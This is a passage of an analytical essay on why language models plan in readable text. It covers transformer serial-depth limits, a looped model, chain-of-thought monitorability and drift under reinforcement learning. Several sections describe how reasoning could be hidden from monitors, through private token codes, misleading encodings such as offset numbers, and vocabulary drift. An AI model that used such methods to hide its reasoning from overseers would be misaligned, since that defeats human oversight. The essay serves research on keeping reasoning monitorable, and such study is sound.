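These results fit the prediction, since a model that reportedly has extra serial steps needs less text. They would also fit if Astra were simply a better model with ordinary depth.

Looping could plausibly help with multi-hop questions in particular. A transformer stores facts in the weights of particular layers. Suppose that in layer 60 it identifies the city a question refers to, but the weights that link that city to its airport are in layer 30. An ordinary model can't go back to layer 30 without emitting a token. A looped model can, because it feeds the output of each loop back through the same layers. If this is what happens in Astra, two models with equal depth could differ a great deal in how many facts they can chain together, and Pachocki's factor of two would be a poor measure of that difference.

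OpenAI's own explanations point to general ability. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published three days after Astra's release, says that models have become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all" because of improved pretraining. OpenAI also says that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than Sol's. Its researcher Tomek Korbak attributes this to more intelligent models, not to architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause another of Astra's new abilities, following instructions about how to word its chain of thought. OpenAI found that this ability rose together with performance without written reasoning, but it does not rule out architecture as a cause of the improvement in performance.

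Unlike outsiders, OpenAI knows the architecture, so these statements deserve weight. But it also has an interest in playing down a design that had just drawn public criticism. "Improved pretraining" also doesn't exclude looping, because a looped architecture that predicts text better for the same computation is one way to improve pretraining.

The gains are compatible with a modest increase in depth. In the experiments on open models that Arike worked on, doubling the number of layers let models do tasks about six times as long without a chain of thought. The same increase would take GPT-5.5 from 3 minutes to about 18, which is within the range estimated for Astra. This calculation is rough, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how deep GPT-5.5 is, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one.

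The swap test can't establish that Astra has much extra depth either. If Astra combines swaps in pairs, as small trained transformers do, a list three times as long takes fewer than two extra rounds. That is about eight more layers, at the 4.8 layers per doubling that Merrill and Sabharwal measured. If Astra works through the swaps one at a time, it would need roughly three times the depth. Only the second case would be hard to reconcile with a small increase in depth per token, and we can't tell from the scores which method Astra uses.

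Better training could also account for much of the improvement. Earlier models may have had enough layers to solve many of these problems in one pass but not learned how. Stronger models often use shorter chains regardless of architecture. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar results. The small gains on Sudoku and KenKen, where one entry often depends on many others, suggest that some serial problems still quickly exceed what Astra can compute in its hidden states.

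Counting to 500 as filler before the answer raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 points, but this result doesn't show which explanation is right. In a model whose loops keep separate stores, filler tokens add only parallel computation. They would also add serial steps if Astra's loops share storage in the way Baert describes. Baert notes that OpenAI didn't specify whether its depth figure is for one token or for a whole generated text.

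The clearest test would compare two models with the same data and training, one looped and one not, and measure how well they answer immediately and how much they write when allowed to. Varying the number of loops in a single model would take less compute, but the model must have been trained with varying numbers of loops. Only OpenAI can run either test on Astra.

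## Why the intermediate tokens are readable language

If the first four premises of the argument from architecture hold, a standard transformer has to carry long chains of serial steps in its tokens. Those premises don't establish the fifth, that the tokens are readable language. Most of the support for the fifth premise comes from how developers train models.

### Any code would do

The theorems about chains of thought require only symbols that the model can write and read back. In the construction that evaluates a circuit gate by gate, the whole chain consists of 0s and 1s. Arbitrary symbols would also work in the cup task. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so a model could number the orders alphabetically, from 1 for A B C D E to 120 for E D C B A, and write one number after each swap. It could also use an arbitrary word for each order.

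| Swap the cups in places | In English | As a number | As an arbitrary word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | The order is now C, B, A, D, E. | 55 | lantern |
| 3 and 5 | The order is now C, B, E, D, A. | 60 | Tuesday |
| 2 and 4 | The order is now C, D, E, B, A. | 66 | gravel |
| 1 and 2 | The order is now D, C, E, B, A. | 90 | seven |

To use the arbitrary words, the feed-forward network needs a table of 1,200 entries, one for each combination of 120 orders and 10 possible swaps. For example, one entry maps "lantern" followed by a swap of places 3 and 5 to "Tuesday". If each word is a single token, tracking a thousand swaps takes a thousand tokens, compared with 5,000 for the version that writes out five letters per line. But a person without the table can't tell from this private code where any cup is.

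A code can also look like ordinary content and mislead the reader. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and can each be calculated from the earlier ones. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads, so that its notes show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It would reach the same final answer, but anyone who read its notes literally would be wrong at every step.

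Levy and colleagues argue that intermediate tokens are best understood as stored state, which is whatever the next forward pass needs to continue. They compare the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The person would write down results, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out most of the thinking behind them. Even accurate notes wouldn't fully explain that thinking. The numbers 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 are all needed to compute 42, but they don't show the formula that connects them. Similarly, a written plan could correctly record which option a model chose at each stage without showing how it compared the options.

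### Where the ordinary meanings come from

Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute readability to a "natural language prior". A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of human text, and to do this well it has to use words roughly as people do. That text includes worked solutions, so the model learns how people set out a calculation or a plan, and which steps usually follow which.

Reinforcement learning starts from this habit. It can only strengthen chains the model already has some chance of writing, and at first nearly all of those are in ordinary language. A code like the one in the table would not help until the model both wrote "lantern" for the right order and read it correctly. OpenAI's Pachocki similarly describes reasoning training as unlocking an ability that pretrained models already had.

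Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the tokens stay readable if the model imitates human text and other training pressures are weak by comparison. They think current reasoning models still meet the second condition, because reinforcement learning has shaped their chains of thought less than pretraining has, but they warn that this could change if developers scale up reinforcement learning a great deal.

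Language models imitate human reasoning as well as human vocabulary, so their chains often do lay out the method, which partly answers Levy and colleagues. By contrast, a text diffusion model might produce one draft that reads "The answer is 8" and a next that reads "The answer is 7". Both drafts are readable, but neither gives a reason for the change.

### Why training can't adjust a token directly

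Training normally improves a network with gradients, which measure how a small change in each number in the network would affect the error. In a continuous chain of thought, the model feeds a vector from one pass into the next, so training can compute a gradient for that vector. It can then adjust the earlier pass to produce a vector that reduces the later pass's error, whether or not that vector resembles any word.

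A token allows no such small change, since nothing lies a hundredth of the way from "lantern" to "Tuesday". Sheffield and colleagues point out that the gradient therefore never travels from the input of one pass back to the output of the pass before. Reinforcement learning works around this by adjusting the probability of each token instead of the token itself. In its simplest form, the update for one attempt is

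change in weights ∝ A × Σₜ ∇ log π(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, zₜ is the token at step t, π is the probability that the model gave it, and A measures how much better this attempt scored than the model's other attempts at the same problem. Every token in the chain gets the same A, whether it helped or not. For inventing a new code, one number per attempt is a much poorer guide than a separate gradient for every component of every vector.

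But the same updates change how later layers read the tokens. Over many updates, a word can come to serve a different function than it does in English, even though no gradient passed through it. Sampling discrete tokens makes this drift slower and less direct, and Sheffield and colleagues expect the search to stay mostly within the range of text the model learned in pretraining.

### Traces that help without meaning anything

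The usefulness of intermediate tokens doesn't have to depend on their meaning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. They used a small Qwen model's design with the vocabulary cut to 944 tokens, leaving about 380 million parameters. Some models learned to write only the path. Others first wrote a log of A*, a standard search algorithm, with an entry for each square it added to its list of candidates or finished exploring. A third group trained on the same mazes and correct paths, but each maze came with the log for a different maze.

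Each model trained on 500,000 problems. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which it found a valid path.

| Training mazes | Log in the training data | New mazes of the same kind | Caves carved by a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Mazes without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Mazes without loops | From another maze | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
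| Randomly placed walls | From another maze | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models that learned from mismatched logs never wrote a valid log for the maze they were given, yet they mostly did as well as the others or better. Reinforcement learning on the final path then further weakened the link between valid logs and correct answers. For the model trained on correct logs and random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The check is strict because a single illegal step makes a whole log invalid, but the decline shows that rewarding answers can weaken a meaning the tokens had at the start.

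These results don't show that a model can do serial reasoning in a private code, meaning symbols that people can't read. In the mismatched data, the log has nothing to do with the maze, so a model that fits this data writes logs that carry no information about the maze, and it can't be storing intermediate results in them. More likely, the logs work like filler tokens or help training in some other way. The experiment does undermine the inference from "the tokens help" to "the tokens mean what they appear to mean".

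### A vocabulary made for the model

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, tested that possibility more directly. They added 64 new tokens to existing language models and trained the models to reason in sequences of at most 128 of these tokens before answering. The tokens had no meaning at first, so any meaning had to come from training.

In the first step, the model saw a question, a written chain of thought, a string of the new tokens and the answer. The new tokens could attend to the written chain, but the answer could not. Anything that the answer needed from the chain therefore had to pass through the new tokens. In the second step, the researchers removed the written chain, and the model learned to produce the new tokens from the question alone. They repeated both steps three times and then applied reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B, they got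 these results on 500 competition mathematics problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens, including the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Blank "pause" tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Training on written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| New tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| New tokens, the two-step training only | 88.0% | 173 |
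| New tokens, the two-step training, then reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 |

The new tokens came within two points of the accuracy of written reasoning at less than a tenth of the length. Their order also carried information, which is impossible with dots. Shuffling them lowered accuracy by about eight points, to roughly the level of the original model. So a network with the same layers can reason using tokens that no one has learned to read.

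But reinforcement learning didn't produce this code on its own. Without the earlier training on written chains, the model did slightly worse than before. The private vocabulary's meanings came from human language, through a procedure the researchers designed for that purpose. This fits the explanation from training well, because it suggests a useful code is hard to reach by trial and error when the symbols start out meaningless.

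The new tokens also did not replace all of the writing on harder problems. On the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model scored 24.4%, compared with 25.6% for written reasoning. It generated 3,438 tokens per problem on average. At most 128 of these could be new tokens, so the model wrote over 3,300 tokens of ordinary text in its response.

### Drift under reinforcement learning

Ordinary reasoning models have no special vocabulary, so any private code would have to grow out of the words they already use. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied when this can happen. They define drift as

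LD(π) = E_x [ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ],

where P is the distribution of chains and answers that people would write for the prompt x, and π is the model's distribution. The KL divergence is zero if the two match and grows as the model gives less probability to what people would write.

When training rewards only correct answers, the expected reward depends on the total probability of the right answer y,

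π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) π(y | x, z),

summed over all possible chains z. Any change in the chains that leaves this total the same costs nothing, and Sullivan and Koller prove that drift then has no upper limit. Supervised training on a fixed set of examples does impose a limit, because a model that strays too far from the examples predicts them badly. The first result establishes that answer-only training permits drift. It doesn't show that drift will occur, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge.

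They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that models may have to perform worse for their reasoning to stay readable. The theorem doesn't fully support that conclusion, because its definition of drift counts answers as well as chains. If people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, a model that is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of at least 0.37, and one that is right 99.9999% of the time has at least 1.06, even if the model's chains are exactly what people would write. By this definition, a model can drift without limit just by becoming more certain of the right answer. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model answers correctly after a chain that would mislead people, the chain's meaning must have changed, but the theorem doesn't require any loss of readability.

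Their experiments are more informative. They trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, either by reinforcement learning or on human solutions, with five runs of each. Other small models then tried to guess each model's answer from the first part of its chain, without seeing the question. Llama and Gemma, which could barely solve such problems before training, produced chains that were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on human solutions. In one of Llama's chains, the cost of grooming a dog had become the cost of the dog. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and its chains showed almost no difference. Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement learning runs were also worse at following one another's chains than models from separate runs on human solutions were, so each reinforcement learning run seems to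 have changed the chains in a different way.

This pattern suggests that models keep using ordinary language when they only need to refine an existing skill and depart from it when they have to find a new one. The test is imperfect because a chain that skips steps is also hard to follow, even if every word has its usual meaning.

### How far frontier models have moved

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought. According to Sullivan and Koller, a penalty for mixing languages made the chains easier to read but reduced performance. They add that bilingual people also mix languages, so the mixing may not be drift.

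Jose (2025), as summarised by Sullivan and Koller, offers stronger evidence. Frontier reasoning models sometimes wrote apparently meaningless passages inside otherwise sensible chains, and removing the passages considerably reduced accuracy. The passages were therefore useful, but deleting them doesn't show whether they held results in a private shorthand or served as filler. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a better test, which replaces a chain with a paraphrase that keeps its ordinary meaning. If accuracy stays the same, the model was relying on that meaning. If accuracy falls, the model may have been using something in the wording that people don't see, although unfamiliar phrasing can also cause errors.

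Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning from a METR evaluation in which the line "Ear illusions." appears between remarks about code. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, reports similar observations by Bronson Schoen of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, whose job includes reading the unedited chains of thought of frontier models. Schoen noticed that words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became much more common as training went on. Schoen estimates that the models use these words in something close to their English sense about a third of the time, and that the meaning is otherwise too vague to pin down. Some of the words have a recognisable function, such as "craft", which tends to mark the point where the model turns from reasoning to composing its answer.

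This is one expert's impression, and outsiders can't easily check it because the companies behind GPT-5, Claude and Gemini supply only summaries of the reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had to leave those models out of *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They gave partial chains of reasoning from 12 open models to two weaker models and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. Over 84,396 chains, those from more accurate models tended to help somewhat less (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked eleventh for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, also among the most accurate, ranked first and third. GPT-OSS writes concisely, so its low rank may reflect missing steps more than strange language.

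OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) predicts that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models improve. It relies on two indirect measures: how much models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Neither measures how far the language in the chains has moved from English.

There is also good evidence that ordinary language remains the default. The odd words that Schoen describes and the passages that Jose found stand out because the text around them is readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests in which models needed a chain of thought to do their tasks well and struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that models had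 little ability to change the style of their reasoning even on request, as one would expect of a deep habit. That habit may be weakening, since OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase models' control over their reasoning style.

### What the architecture contributes

The models in the maze experiment have the same basic design as Qwen's language models, with the same layers, attention and feedback through tokens. Qwen's models write their reasoning in English, while the maze models write coordinates and costs because they trained only on search logs. The difference must therefore come from the training data.

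The architecture has a less direct effect. It makes the model store its intermediate results as discrete tokens, which gradients can't reshape as they do vectors, and it sends those results through the same output that was pretrained to imitate human text. A transformer with a separate set of symbols for its own use, like the one Ramji and colleagues built, has the same limit on serial steps, but nothing pushes it to use those symbols as people use words.

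The word "textual" in the argument's conclusion therefore covers two facts with different causes. The serial limit helps explain why models put their working into tokens. People can read those tokens because models learned from human writing and later training has not yet changed how they write very much. The tokens could become unreadable without any change to the architecture if developers train models long enough on problems for which human writing offers no good method.

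## Whether written planning reflects the architecture or something about agents

Explaining why planning became textual means explaining why a system works out the consequences of its actions at all, why a language model spreads this work over many forward passes, and why it uses words that people can read. The argument from architecture mainly addresses the second question, but its conclusion, that no deep fact about agency explains textual planning, covers all three.

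### Why search, why outside the pass, and why in words

A system searches because of the problem it faces. Working out consequences helps when the right action depends on details of the situation that no stored policy of manageable size covers. This is equally true of a person, a chess program and a language model.

The architecture explains much of why models search in written text rather than within a single forward pass, since a standard transformer can send results back to its lower layers only as tokens. Training also contributes, because models write out some steps that their layers could have combined, and it explains most of why the tokens are words.

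One way to check these answers is to change one factor and leave the others alone.

| What changes | Does the system still search? | Does the search have to pass through tokens? | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem becomes one that a small stored policy solves | It has no need to | There is no search to pass on | There is nothing to read |
| The model gets an internal loop long enough for the whole plan | Yes | No | Only what the model still writes |
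| The model learns to reason in a private vocabulary | Yes | Yes | No |

A claim about agents in general would have to hold across all these changes. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak gives two reasons to expect readable reasoning: transformers can't do sufficiently complicated computations internally, and agents "will have a tendency to externalize their plans". The second reason is worded as a claim about agents, but Korbak's evidence for it is that language models often fail to keep information out of their chain of thought when told to. All these models learned from human text, so this is evidence of a habit of language models. It gives no reason to think that a robot controller trained without text would have the same tendency.

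### Three positions on what the text shows

A theory of agency here means a general claim about what capable goal-directed systems do, whatever they are made of. People who agree on how transformers work can still disagree about whether written planning supports such a theory.

On one view, the text is no evidence either way. Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, describes the window into machine reasoning as something people got "for free, as a side effect of the architecture". Extended to agency, the argument runs:

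1. A plan with many dependent steps needs some way to carry each result to the next step.
2. In a standard transformer, only tokens can do this.
3. Any system that plans on this hardware will therefore write, whichever theory of agency is true.
4. An observation that every theory predicts equally well supports none of them.

On another view, written planning confirms the theory:

1. The theory implies that capable systems choose actions by working out what they lead to.
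2. It implies nothing about the medium.
3. Capable models do work out consequences, and on hard problems they do much worse when they can't.
4. The theory's main prediction has therefore come true.

The second premise fits at least some of the literature. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, even though evolution never selected for either. This defines the ability by what it achieves and doesn't specify what form the thinking takes.

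The remaining view is that the text counts against the theory, because some theorists did have expectations about the medium. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that words are an inadequate representation for general intelligence. The argument then runs:

1. If words are inadequate, a system that approaches general intelligence should do its important thinking in some other form.
2. The most capable models do much of their hardest work through words.
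3. The expectation was therefore wrong, which is a reason to trust the rest of the theory less.

### What cancels out and what doesn't

Some invented numbers show where these positions part ways. Suppose a theory gives a 90% chance that a capable model plans, and a rival theory, on which capable models rely mostly on stored responses, gives 60%. Both accept that a standard transformer that plans will do so in text with a probability of 95%. The chance of seeing written planning is then

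0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 on the theory, and 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 on the rival.

The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, because the 95% cancels out. So the view that text is no evidence is right about the medium but wrong about the planning, because seeing a model plan is still some evidence that capable systems plan.

Written plans are weak evidence that capable systems generally plan, because human text is full of plans and a model that imitates it will write them either way. If imitation alone makes written planning 85% likely, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1. Planning that a system learned without human demonstrations, such as the look-ahead inside Leela's chess network, is better evidence.

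Written planning counts against a theory only if the theory assigns it a low probability even in a standard transformer. If that probability is 30% rather than 95%, the theory gives written planning an overall probability of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the ratio to the first rival drops to about 0.47. This argument therefore depends on whether anyone predicted that a capable system would avoid using words even on hardware that offers no other way to do long computations.

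Yudkowsky's claim differs from that prediction. He argued that words record only the surface of human thought, so imitating them is a poor way to build a powerful mind. His claim is about training material and the form that general intelligence naturally takes, not about where a transformer would keep its intermediate results.

Even so, results since 2022 count against part of the claim. Models that learned mainly from text and then practised on problems have made a lot of progress, and words have been enough to record the intermediate results of difficult mathematics, despite the limited information they carry. If the claim is taken to mean that words couldn't support advanced reasoning, it was wrong.

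A defender of the original claim can reply that the thinking could be non-verbal and the text only notes on it, since a model's internal vectors hold far more information than its tokens. This is consistent with what is known about transformers, but it makes the claim harder to test, because almost any text could count as notes.

A fairer test would give a system both words and some other medium, train it in a way that favours neither, and see which it comes to rely on. Ramji and colleagues have come closest so far by adding a private vocabulary to Qwen3-8B, but the vocabulary became useful only with help from written reasoning. This suggests that words are hard to displace once a model has learned to reason in them, but it doesn't show that they are the best medium.

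Some philosophers have expected language to matter to thought for reasons unrelated to transformers. Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, critically assess José Luis Bermúdez's view that thinking about one's own thoughts requires inner speech, because a person can examine a thought only if inner speech holds it in mind. If that were true of every thinker, any agent that checks and revises its own plans would need language, and agency would help explain why the plans are written in words. An emitted token plays a similar role in a transformer by making a result available to every layer. But a meaningless symbol would do this just as well, so the parallel supports the need for something the model can reread more than the need for language.

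### A transformer deep enough never to need tokens

If a transformer had the usual training data and enough layers to fit every plan it needed into one forward pass, it would face the same problems and still benefit from working out consequences, but it would no longer have to write anything down to do so. This holds only for problems up to some size, because no fixed number of layers is believed to be enough for planning problems of every size.

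This supports the architectural explanation of why models *must* write. Search would continue without the text. It also means that a lack of written planning would not be evidence that the system didn't plan, which matters to anyone who uses the text to measure how much a model plans.

Even if the model could stop writing out steps, it might not, because it would have learned from the same worked solutions as any other model. Training might also fail to find weights that use all the layers, as the experiments with parity suggest.

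Text has other uses that extra layers can't replace. Some systems compress a full context into a written summary and continue from it, and others have several agents that send one another messages. Sheffield and colleagues treat each of these as a single AI system, and its opaque serial depth is still that of one pass if everything passed on is text. A very deep model in such a system could plan internally, but it would still have to write the plan down for its successor or another agent, unless the developers gave it a way to pass on vectors.

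A reader would then see plans that look the same as before but serve a different purpose. Some would be the reasoning that produces a decision, and others would report decisions already made. Researchers can tell them apart by changing the text partway through and checking whether the model's later actions also change. If they don't, the model made its decision outside the written plan.

Ordinary scaling won't produce this model any time soon. In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023), Fabien Roger extrapolated from existing models and estimated that a transformer with 2,000 layers would have about 3,000 trillion parameters. Roger called the extrapolation highly speculative, and other fits to the same kind of data gave 1,270 and 1,820 layers for a model of that size. To build the model in the thought experiment, a developer would have to change the architecture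 so that information could loop inside it.

### A person with and without paper

*An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* compares a language model to a person who can't remember thoughts directly and has to write each one down and read it back. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for information that a model passes to itself as vectors instead of words.) Such a person could still do mathematics or write programs, but slowly and painfully. If their memory came back, they could work out the same plans in their head.

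We would not say that a person acquired goals when they lost their memory, or lost those goals when it returned. Losing or regaining memory changes where they keep a plan and perhaps how long a plan they can manage. In this respect the analogy favours the architectural explanation.

But an ordinary person needs paper mostly because their memory is limited. In the cup task, a patient person can follow a thousand swaps of five cups without writing anything, because the current order is only five letters long and each swap changes two of them. With 50 cups, each swap still takes one serial step, but the same person will need paper for even a short list of swaps because the order no longer fits in their memory.

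A transformer that answers in one pass has nearly the opposite problem. It can access the whole list of swaps at every layer, so it doesn't have trouble remembering the input, but it can run out of steps that depend on earlier ones. Generating tokens gives it both more steps and more room to store results, while paper mainly gives a person more room.

Two systems can write the same plan because of different limitations, and the text doesn't show which limitation was responsible. But if a person relied on their notes, the notes show that the person considered several options and rejected some, whatever the reason for writing them. A model's chain of thought is evidence of planning in the same way, as long as the model actually uses it.

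The analogy also explains why the absence of written planning is weak evidence that no planning occurred. A person who sits silently for ten minutes and then announces an itinerary has obviously planned, despite writing nothing down. When a language model answers immediately, an observer doesn't even see a pause that would suggest planning.

### Brains have a serial limit too

Cognitive scientists argued in the 1980s that the brain, like a transformer, can take only a few steps in a row. Feldman and Ballard proposed in 1982 that models of the mind should be massively parallel instead of resembling serial computers. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, called the "remarkably small number of sequential time steps involved in intelligent activity" the most obvious constraint that biology places on theories of cognition.

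Feldman (1986) notes in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* that people react in a few hundred milliseconds across a wide range of tasks, only about 100 times as long as a single neuron takes to switch. So the brain has to recognise a face or understand a word in about 100 steps. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* points out that the best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general.

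Feldman concluded that the brain has to do most of its work in parallel, with knowledge stored directly in its connections. Fetching stored instructions and carrying them out one at a time, as a conventional computer does, would be too slow by many orders of magnitude. This reasoning has the same form as the circuit argument about transformers, because in both, the number of steps available limits what kind of computation is possible.

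Feldman applied the rule only to simple behaviours. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes has time for about 200,000 steps, if each takes three milliseconds. The limit on a quick reaction therefore implies that deliberate planning takes many rounds, but it doesn't limit the planning itself. Other machines also need many rounds to plan, though they differ in how one round passes its results to the next.

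| Machine | What limits one round | How results reach the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | About 100 neuron steps in a quick reaction | As activity inside the brain |
| Ordinary computer | The few operations a processor can do in one clock cycle | Through memory |
| Standard transformer | The number of layers | As emitted tokens |
| Transformer with a continuous chain of thought | The number of layers | As vectors |

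Any machine with limited speed needs time for a long chain of dependent steps, so anything that plans far ahead has to spread the work over time. This is true of agents in general, but also of calculators. Only machines that cannot pass results internally from one round of computation to the next need to put them into tokens.

The comparison also suggests there may be more to the resemblance between brains and language models. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour has a throughput of about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in at least a billion. They ask why people can think about only one thing at a time when the brain does so much in parallel, and they consider this contrast unexplained. A transformer similarly does a large amount of computation in parallel and then outputs a single token.

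Roger suggested a reason why such a bottleneck might be useful. Choosing one token forces the system to pick out the important information, discard noise and commit to one line of reasoning. Human thought seems to work somewhat like this, since one definite thought tends to follow another. If Roger is right, even a system with a wide internal channel might do better to pass its results through a narrow one. This would be a general fact about reasoning, and it would help explain why models plan outside a single pass.

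This suggestion has little direct support so far. Roger based it partly on introspection, and Zheng and Meister treat the human bottleneck as a puzzle instead of an advantage. Human thinking and transformers could also have narrow channels for unrelated reasons. The suggestion is testable, though. If it is right, models that can choose between vectors and discrete symbols should keep using discrete symbols for long problems, even when vectors are no harder to train.

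### The best program depends on the hardware

The brain comparison suggests that a theory of capable agents ought to mention what the agents run on. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed such a theory in the 1990s. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from the classical idea of perfect rationality. An agent function f gives an action for every possible history of observations, and V(f, E) is the expected utility it earns in a set of environments E. The perfectly rational agent has the function

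f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E),

where the maximum is over all functions. Nothing in this definition refers to a machine, and Russell and Subramanian object that usually no machine can carry the function out. Finding the best action takes time, and the world doesn't wait. A chess program that searched every line to the end would choose the right move, but its clock would run out long before.

They therefore define a bounded-optimal agent, which has the best program that its machine M can run:

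l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E).

L_M is the set of all programs that run on the machine M. The time a program spends computing counts as part of its behaviour, and the best program for one machine may not be the best for another.

The best program for an agent can depend on the speed of its machine. In an example adapted from the paper, an agent can choose an action by one of three procedures, whose qualities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the agent must act within six seconds, the best program under Russell and Subramanian's theorem for fixed deadlines is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time, which is the five-second one. On a machine twice as fast, with the same environment and utility function, the seven-second procedure takes 3.5 seconds and becomes the best program.

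Writing out a plan can be treated in the same way. Suppose that an immediate answer takes one forward pass and has a quality of 0.5, while a written plan takes 101 passes and has a quality of 0.9. If each pass costs c, another of the theorems says that the best program uses the procedure with the largest value of

quality − c × time.

Writing is then better whenever the penalty c is below 0.4/100 = 0.004. If a deeper network raises the quality of the immediate answer to 0.85, writing is better only when c is below 0.0005. These numbers are invented, but they show that whether writing is better depends on the architecture, the problem and c together. Better performance in a single pass makes writing worthwhile less often, though it may still be worthwhile in some cases.

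On this view, architecture and agency both help explain why a particular system plans in text. The best program depends on the aim, which comes from the task and the utility function, together with the constraint imposed by the machine.

The choice between architecture and agency makes sense for questions about differences between systems. If a chess program and a language model both search, but only the language model writes its search down as text, the difference comes from how they are built and trained. If the same language model writes a long plan for a delivery route but names the capital of France immediately, the difference comes from the problem, because the architecture is the same in both cases. The claim that no deep fact about agency explains textual planning is easiest to defend when it is about differences between systems.

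Bounded optimality gives weaker support than it may seem to for the idea that capable systems plan. Russell and Subramanian define an agent by what it does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at ...". They deliberately allow for the view that a system can do the right thing without planning or reasoning. If a stored policy performs better than planning on a given machine, the bounded-optimal program for that machine is a stored policy.

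The theory also gives no reason to expect readable text. The best program could be any program the machine can run, including one that uses tokens as a private code. Russell and Subramanian discuss Daniel Dennett's example of a philosophy department choosing among PhD applicants, and agree with him that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating". If training pushed models to the best program for their hardware, their chains of thought could well become less like English.

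Real training doesn't do that, because it starts from human text and tends to stay close to it. Learnability is therefore a third influence, beside the aim and the hardware. Russell and Subramanian's definition leaves learnability out because it covers only which program is best, not how that program would be found.

### What Lanham and Roger expected

An explanation is more convincing if someone used it to predict the outcome. Researchers already knew in 2021 that written steps helped, and Nye and colleagues had cited the fixed number of layers as one reason. It was not yet known whether more capable systems would continue to reason in text.

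In August 2022, two years before o1, Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight", which meant making a language model think out loud and using that reasoning to oversee it. Researchers would first need tests of whether the written reasoning was responsible for the answer, then models that pass those tests, and finally tools to detect reasoning that people disapprove of, such as reasoning about deception or gaining power.

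Lanham was proposing research more than making a forecast. He argued that the approach was practical based on recent test results, including 50.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, rather than a theorem or an estimate of serial depth. He treated the serial limit as something a designer could adjust, and suggested giving a model fewer layers so that it could do less serial work internally and would have to depend more on what it wrote. Ideally, the extra written steps would make up for the lost depth, but Lanham warned that if they didn't, the model might fall behind its competitors.

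One commenter on the proposal expected that larger models trained end to end would eventually beat models with human-readable intermediate steps, as had happened in other areas of AI. Another warned that rewarding correct conclusions would make the written words drift from their human meaning. The widespread adoption of reasoning models has so far gone against the first prediction. Some evidence supports the second, but the drift is still limited in most models whose reasoning outsiders can read.

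Roger's essay of 2023 does make a forecast, and serial limits are one of its stated reasons. It combines three hypotheses about the first AI systems able to automate all cognitive tasks:

- Language models will be at the core of these systems.
- A single forward pass will not be enough to find an effective plan to defeat humanity.
- The models will solve complex tasks by writing English text, including the results of intermediate computations.

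Roger thought there was about a 20% chance that all of this would turn out true, assuming such systems arrived before 2030. The scenario was worth preparing for, though Roger didn't consider it the most likely outcome.

The essay gives different reasons for different parts of the forecast. Serial limits explain why the models would need to generate tokens. Roger notes that even if only one token in ten is useful, generating 4,000 tokens allows 400 times as many serial steps as reading the same number. Training explains why the tokens would be in English. Pretraining teaches a model most of what it knows about how to reason, and Roger expected that reinforcement learning would struggle to rebuild this knowledge around a new language.

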